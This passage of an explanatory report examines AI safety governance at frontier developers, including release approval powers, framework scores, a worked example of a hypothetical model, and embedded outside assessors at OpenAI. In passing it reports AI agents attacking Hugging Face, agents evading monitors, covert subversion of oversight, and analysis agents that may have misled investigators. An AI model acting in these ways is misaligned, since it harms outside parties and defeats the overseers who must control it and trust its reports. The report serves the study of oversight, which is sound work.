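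Anthropic shows the trust a deployment decision and the reports behind it before going ahead, and consults it on changes to the policy, but neither role gives the trust a veto. Its main power is over the board. Schuett notes that it can elect and remove some of the directors. That could change the company's direction over months but would rarely stop a launch planned for next week. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026, so the details may have changed.

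Under these rules, OpenAI's chief executive and board can stop a release, but nobody on its safety staff can. Anthropic's officer apparently can by withholding approval, though Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's role is to decide or to advise. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 would give its head of safety a veto over training runs, but not over releases. Formal power may also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days.

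### What companies have promised in writing

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One or two researchers proposed the scores and two others reviewed them. They scored firm promises higher than phrases such as "may consider".

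Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while the median was 18%. On governance, the median was 20%. A company that copied the best existing promise on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most developers could improve a great deal without inventing anything. The criteria that bear most directly on independent approval gave these results:

| What the framework promises | Anthropic | OpenAI | Best of the twelve |
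|---|---|---|---|
| An executive responsible for risk | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| A committee that advises on risk decisions | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| People whose job is to challenge management | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| Oversight by a board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| An oversight body beyond the board | 75% | 0% | 75% |

Of the two leading companies, Anthropic has a senior officer but no standing advisory committee, while OpenAI has a committee but no such officer. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic scored high for external audit, but that mark covers only whether it follows its procedures, not whether they work.

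The scores cover only written promises, so they don't reflect good unwritten habits or broken promises. The researchers also judged whether a process existed without judging its quality, so OpenAI could score 90% for its advisory group even if its chief executive ignored every recommendation. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

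European rules now push companies to assign these jobs. A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Gomez and colleagues write that the code's eighth commitment requires a signatory to define and document who is responsible for checking that its risk processes are adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets the company decide who does the checking and how, so a developer could comply even with a weak audit department.

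OpenAI responded to these rules and a similar Californian law with its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. The directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee the risks for EU purposes. For deployment decisions, the document refers to the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides. The directors in Ireland may therefore have to answer for a decision made elsewhere.

OpenAI also promises to assess the new framework at least once a year and to run regular legal and compliance reviews. This partly fills the gap behind its zero for internal audit. But the company's legal department runs the update process, and lawyers who advise management don't have the independence of auditors who report to the board. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish directors for oversight, and OpenAI promises to publish the reasons for them within 30 days.

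California's law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer breaks its own framework. This gives developers some reason to keep the promises in their frameworks, but it may also tempt them to promise less.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer combines these arrangements while training a model called Alder. The developer's head of safety reports to the chief executive, not to research, and the chief executive can't dismiss her without the board's consent. Safety specialists work in the research teams but report to her.

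| Stage | Who supplies the evidence | Who challenges it | Who approves | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Researchers write a safety case for the tasks, graders and sandbox | Safety engineers who did not help to design the run | Head of safety | Chief executive |
| During training | Researchers and the specialist in their team, from logs and alerts | Safety engineers on call | Anyone on call may pause the run; the head of safety approves a restart | Chief executive, while the run stays paused |
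| Internal use | Capability testers, with help from researchers | A second team that tries to get higher scores and escape the sandbox | Head of safety | Chief executive, who must tell the board committee before overruling her |
| Release | Testers and safeguard engineers | Safety engineers and outside specialists | Head of safety and chief executive, who must both agree | Board committee |
| After release | Staff who monitor use and investigate incidents | Product and research staff, who may dispute the findings | Head of safety, who may restrict the model at once | Board committee |

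Before training, the safety engineers find that 40 of Alder's 1,000 practice tasks are impossible, and the researchers remove them. Three weeks into the run, the specialist notices that a changed setting lets the graders read the model's reasoning. She pauses the run, and the head of safety lets it restart that evening after a researcher corrects the setting.

Alder then scores 38% on a cyber test, below the company's indicative threshold of 50%. A researcher thinks the harness is discarding the model's reasoning between steps. The second team fixes this, and the score rises to 54%. The head of safety therefore requires stronger safeguards before employees may use the model. The head of research appeals, arguing that no attacker would have such a good harness. If the chief executive sides with him, she must give the board committee her reasons in writing before anyone uses the model.

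Researchers supplied much of the important knowledge in this example, and one of them produced the evidence against a quick launch, but they did not make the final decision about it. Pausing is easy because it loses only a few hours of training, while restarting, internal use and release all need approval from people outside research. Internal auditors would later check a sample of these decisions, including pauses that nobody appealed, and report to the board.

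### Friction, capture and lack of skill

These measures take time. Schuett lists added friction as a limitation of internal audit, and Chen argued for integration partly on the grounds that it speeds up releases. If a company releases a model every 110 days, a ten-day review at the end takes up 9% of the interval. If specialists in the research team have done seven days of that work during training, the remaining three days take up 3%. Sharing knowledge early therefore shortens the independent review. A developer can also reserve the full procedure for large training runs and models near a threshold, and give routine updates a short check.

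Capture by management is harder to prevent, because executives control most of what a reviewer wants. OpenAI's one-year terms for its advisory group bring in fresh views, as the company intends, but also let leadership drop a persistent critic without dismissing anyone. The director of Naval Reactors, by contrast, has a standard term of eight years. A board can protect the heads of safety and audit by requiring its own approval for their appointment, pay and removal.

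Records also help. OpenAI documents its advisory group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. That means an employee could notice if the company released a model against the group's advice. But employees who notice might not object. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's framework only 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because it offers a way to raise concerns but doesn't promise protection from retaliation.

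A reviewer who lacks the skill to disagree with researchers may leave a company less safe than it would be with no review. Suppose that 10% of safety cases contain a serious flaw and that reviewers never reject a sound one. If a skilled reviewer catches 70% of the flawed cases, about 3% of those that pass are flawed. If a weak reviewer catches 20%, the figure is about 8%, only slightly better than the 10% with no review. If researchers also become less careful because they expect someone else to check, and 15% of their cases are now flawed, then about 12% of the cases that pass the weak reviewer are flawed, which is worse than with no review.

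An AI developer should find this problem easier to solve than a bank or a regulator would, because it already employs many of the people who could do the job. It can lend engineers to the safety team for a few months, pay safety engineers as much as researchers, and hire outside specialists for tests that its own staff can't run. But an engineer on loan may hesitate to stop a project run by the research manager they will return to.

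## Outside assessors with inside access

An assessor who works for another organisation has no such manager to return to. She can tell a developer that its model is dangerous without risking her next promotion, but she knows only what the developer shows her. Embedded assessment is meant to fix this. She works inside the company, with access to its unreleased models, records and staff, while someone else pays her salary. If this works, assessors can learn what researchers know without sharing their managers, and the argument for integration can no longer rely on one of the two further claims it needs.

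### What the assessor has to see

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence" for safety claims. An assessor who can only confirm a claim adds little. To be able to reach a different conclusion from the developer, she needs:

- the models, including unreleased ones and checkpoints (copies saved during training), with their raw reasoning
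- the training data and records, which show what the developer rewarded and when a habit began
- the monitoring logs, which show what models did during real work inside the company
- the staff, who can explain a strange result or mention records she didn't know existed
- the freedom to publish, including the freedom to state what the developer withheld

She also needs a lot of each. Suppose agents try to evade their monitors in one run in 10,000. An assessor who reads 300 transcripts chosen at random has about a 3% chance of seeing an attempt. With 30,000 transcripts and a reliable way to search them, the chance is about 95%. If the developer picks the transcripts by searching for known signs of trouble, even a large set may leave out misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for.

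Outside assessors may also be unable to tell whether a system's safeguards work if they don't have access to the final version. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. OpenAI says it then fixed a problem and confirmed the fix with its own tests. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

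### METR and Redwood's two visits

METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI under two agreements in the summer of 2026. The agreement that gave them more access to the company's systems also put tighter limits on what they could publish.

The first was a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system, from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI's employees accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. With this access, they found several weaknesses that OpenAI had missed, including a possible way for its coding agents to act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact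 sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

The second agreement, reached on 29 July, covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first offered two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They also couldn't run the model mainly responsible for the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either.

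The return visits made a large difference. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196, picked by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check whether these transcripts were enough, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. An assessor who had to accept the first selection could not have made that check.

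The scope was limited, though, to seven questions agreed by the two sides, including one that OpenAI had added about whether the benchmark contributed to the misbehaviour. They left out the questions that would have tested OpenAI's own decisions: how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would help. According to The Decoder, METR had wanted incident investigations to cover training and repairs as well, and acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

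The incident agreement had better publication terms than the monitoring pilot. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, but the investigators could describe the terms and state whether the redactions hid information important to their conclusions. They reported, for example, that OpenAI had removed some context about how it trained the main model. As in the economists' models of disclosure, readers can be suspicious when they know that something is missing, but readers of the monitoring summary had no such warning.

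Developers can evidently accept a statement about redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) included one after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their most capable internal models. By contrast, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

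### Two pledges in September

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators from outside the company, whatever its competitors did. The same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, and spoke of "employee-like access". That is a high standard, because an employee can search the company's files, overhear a disagreement and ask a colleague about it.

Nine days later, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that developers begin such a programme at once, starting with how they monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It also recommended that the work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

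OpenAI published its own expectations the next day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, counts four areas for assessment and seven principles, including giving the developer time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This rule is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but it makes less sense for a finding that executives ignored a warning, which has no technical fix.

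Anthropic gave METR near-employee access, which is closer to the September promise than anything OpenAI has announced. However, that access did not include model architectures, which can affect how easily a model can be monitored. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a recent report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development as an example of the concerns that outside scrutiny can raise.

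### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, Transluce builds tools for examining model behaviour, and Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides | Main limit |
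|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers without safeguards detecting it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some staff | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and may withhold material |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Covers one run |
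| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety cases | May not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through the models' internal workings | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the most detailed plan. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports, according to the terms reproduced in Zvi's newsletter, thezvi. Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting oversight, that demanding tests don't elicit such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Checking the third claim requires the company's own logs, so a tester with access only to the finished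 model could not do it.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo can still use what employees say to decide where to look. But if an employee describes a meeting that left no written record, OpenAI decides whether the account appears. Apollo may then say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

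METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, so it can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. The run is still in the research stage, the stage at which warnings went unread before the Hugging Face attack. However, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two organizations agreeing on its scope.

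Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site from early December. They can request more access during the pilot, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, subject to OpenAI's redactions, and will give the complete version to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also bring access disputes to that committee.

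The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most awkward of Transluce's terms. A developer's most dangerous model may be one it hasn't released, like the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The committee will learn what Transluce finds about such models, but the public won't.

OpenAI chose all four organisations. Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and a workspace. METR also took no payment for the incident investigation, and says this is its standard policy. Neither would lose a fee by reporting something OpenAI dislikes, but both could lose access.

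### Whether this is employee-level access

Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried engineer would have good reason to keep quiet.

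Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't independent if the company decides much of what the investigators examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article objects to are in the assessors' announcements. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October made the same complaint, and one of them, Korbak, called Altman's promise an "overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing.

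Zvi points out that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which may be a more serious gap. The assessors will study models, tests and monitors, but nobody will check whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the right evidence before a launch, or whether an executive overruled the group. Access to Slack would matter more for those checks than it does for Apollo's tests. The checks would also resemble internal audit, which OpenAI's written framework doesn't promise.

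OpenAI replies that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment. It says assessors may ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The Straits Times also reports that developers fear evaluators could take secrets to rivals.

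These reasons justify some of the restrictions. An assessor who has seen a new training method will remember it even if her laptop stays in the building. Slack also contains trade secrets and personal matters unrelated to safety. OpenAI can reduce these risks with cooling-off periods, which its protocols include, and with limits on what an assessor copies or publishes. Confidentiality seems a weaker reason for OpenAI to know which employees have approached an assessor, since those employees already know the secrets and the assessor has agreed to keep them confidential.

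Still, Zvi thinks the assessments are worth having, because the partners are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. If the follow-up with Transluce goes ahead in early 2027, it should last about eight weeks and cover how test results affect release decisions, which is closer to the question of who makes those decisions and on what evidence.

### What laws and the White House accord add

The White House accord of 29 September gave OpenAI another reason to invite assessors. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the November assessments support its commitments under the accord. If they do, a company can act on the accord by choosing its own assessors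 and negotiating terms with each.

Illinois and California go further than relying on developers' promises. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so developers there won't be able to drop outside scrutiny when it becomes inconvenient. California's registry of auditors could help the public tell qualified auditors from consultants friendly to developers. Neither measure makes auditors independent by itself. If a developer chooses its auditor from a list and pays for the audit, it can still pick the least demanding one. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly once the plants they inspected no longer chose or paid them.

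| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | The investigators' employers; OpenAI supplied computing credits |
| Transluce pilot | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing power and equipment |
| White House accord, as OpenAI has applied it | OpenAI | Depends on the agreement |
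| Illinois audits and California registry | The developer, unless the rules assign an auditor | The developer, unless the rules provide a common fund |

The last row describes the usual commercial arrangement, in which a company hires its own auditor. A state could avoid this conflict of interest by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning auditors itself. It would also need to specify what auditors can access, because an auditor with a legal mandate but no access to training records could confirm little more than that a policy exists.

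The word "audit" can cover very different amounts of work. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an institute launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, the former head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, has defined four AI Assurance Levels. A law that named a required level could stop a developer from presenting a week of document review as equal to months of work inside its systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system may protect AI companies more than it protects people, and this warning applies if the law lacks such detail.

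### Where outside assessment is weak

An assessor who depends on goodwill for access has a reason not to annoy the developer. Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027, and METR hopes for another look at the monitoring system, but neither has a final agreement. Both may report exactly what they find, though they know that a harsh report could make OpenAI less eager to invite them back. Transluce's promise to publish refused requests helps, since it gives OpenAI a reason to grant reasonable ones. A lawsuit, by contrast, can force a company to produce documents it would never show an invited assessor. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, citing 80 incidents of "loss of control".

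Some assessors also help developers build their products. Goodfire will use its platform to find faults in OpenAI's training runs, and Zvi thinks this looks like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an organisation that improves a model is in a poor position to declare it safe.

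Apollo has a milder version of the same conflict. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the two organisations developed tests for hidden misbehaviour and tried a training method that cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. That work gives Apollo valuable experience for its new assessment. But if OpenAI still uses the method, Apollo will partly be judging its own work, and it may trust tests that it helped to design. Someone else should check that part of the assessment.

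Few people can do this work, and METR does much of it. It took part in the review of four developers in early 2026, the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, both summer visits and the November programme. If METR has a blind spot, several supposedly separate checks may share it. Annual audits will need many more people, and the obvious candidates already work for the developers.

The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled the investigators. An assessor can therefore be independent of the company's managers and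 still depend on the company's model to read the evidence. Using another developer's model would help, if OpenAI allowed assessors to share its transcripts outside the company.

Better tools can sometimes reduce the need for staff on site. MINT Research describes tests run by secure computation, which lets an evaluation run without either side revealing its secrets. It quotes Google DeepMind staff as saying that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. This method would suit a confidential test of biological knowledge, because the developer couldn't train its model on the questions, but it wouldn't help anyone find out why a research team ignored a warning.

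Finally, none of these assessors can stop a training run or a release. METR and Redwood could report the flaws they found in OpenAI's monitoring, but it was up to OpenAI to fix them. Transluce's full report will go to directors who can reverse a decision, but only at the end of a six-week study, and OpenAI doesn't have to postpone a launch until they have read it.
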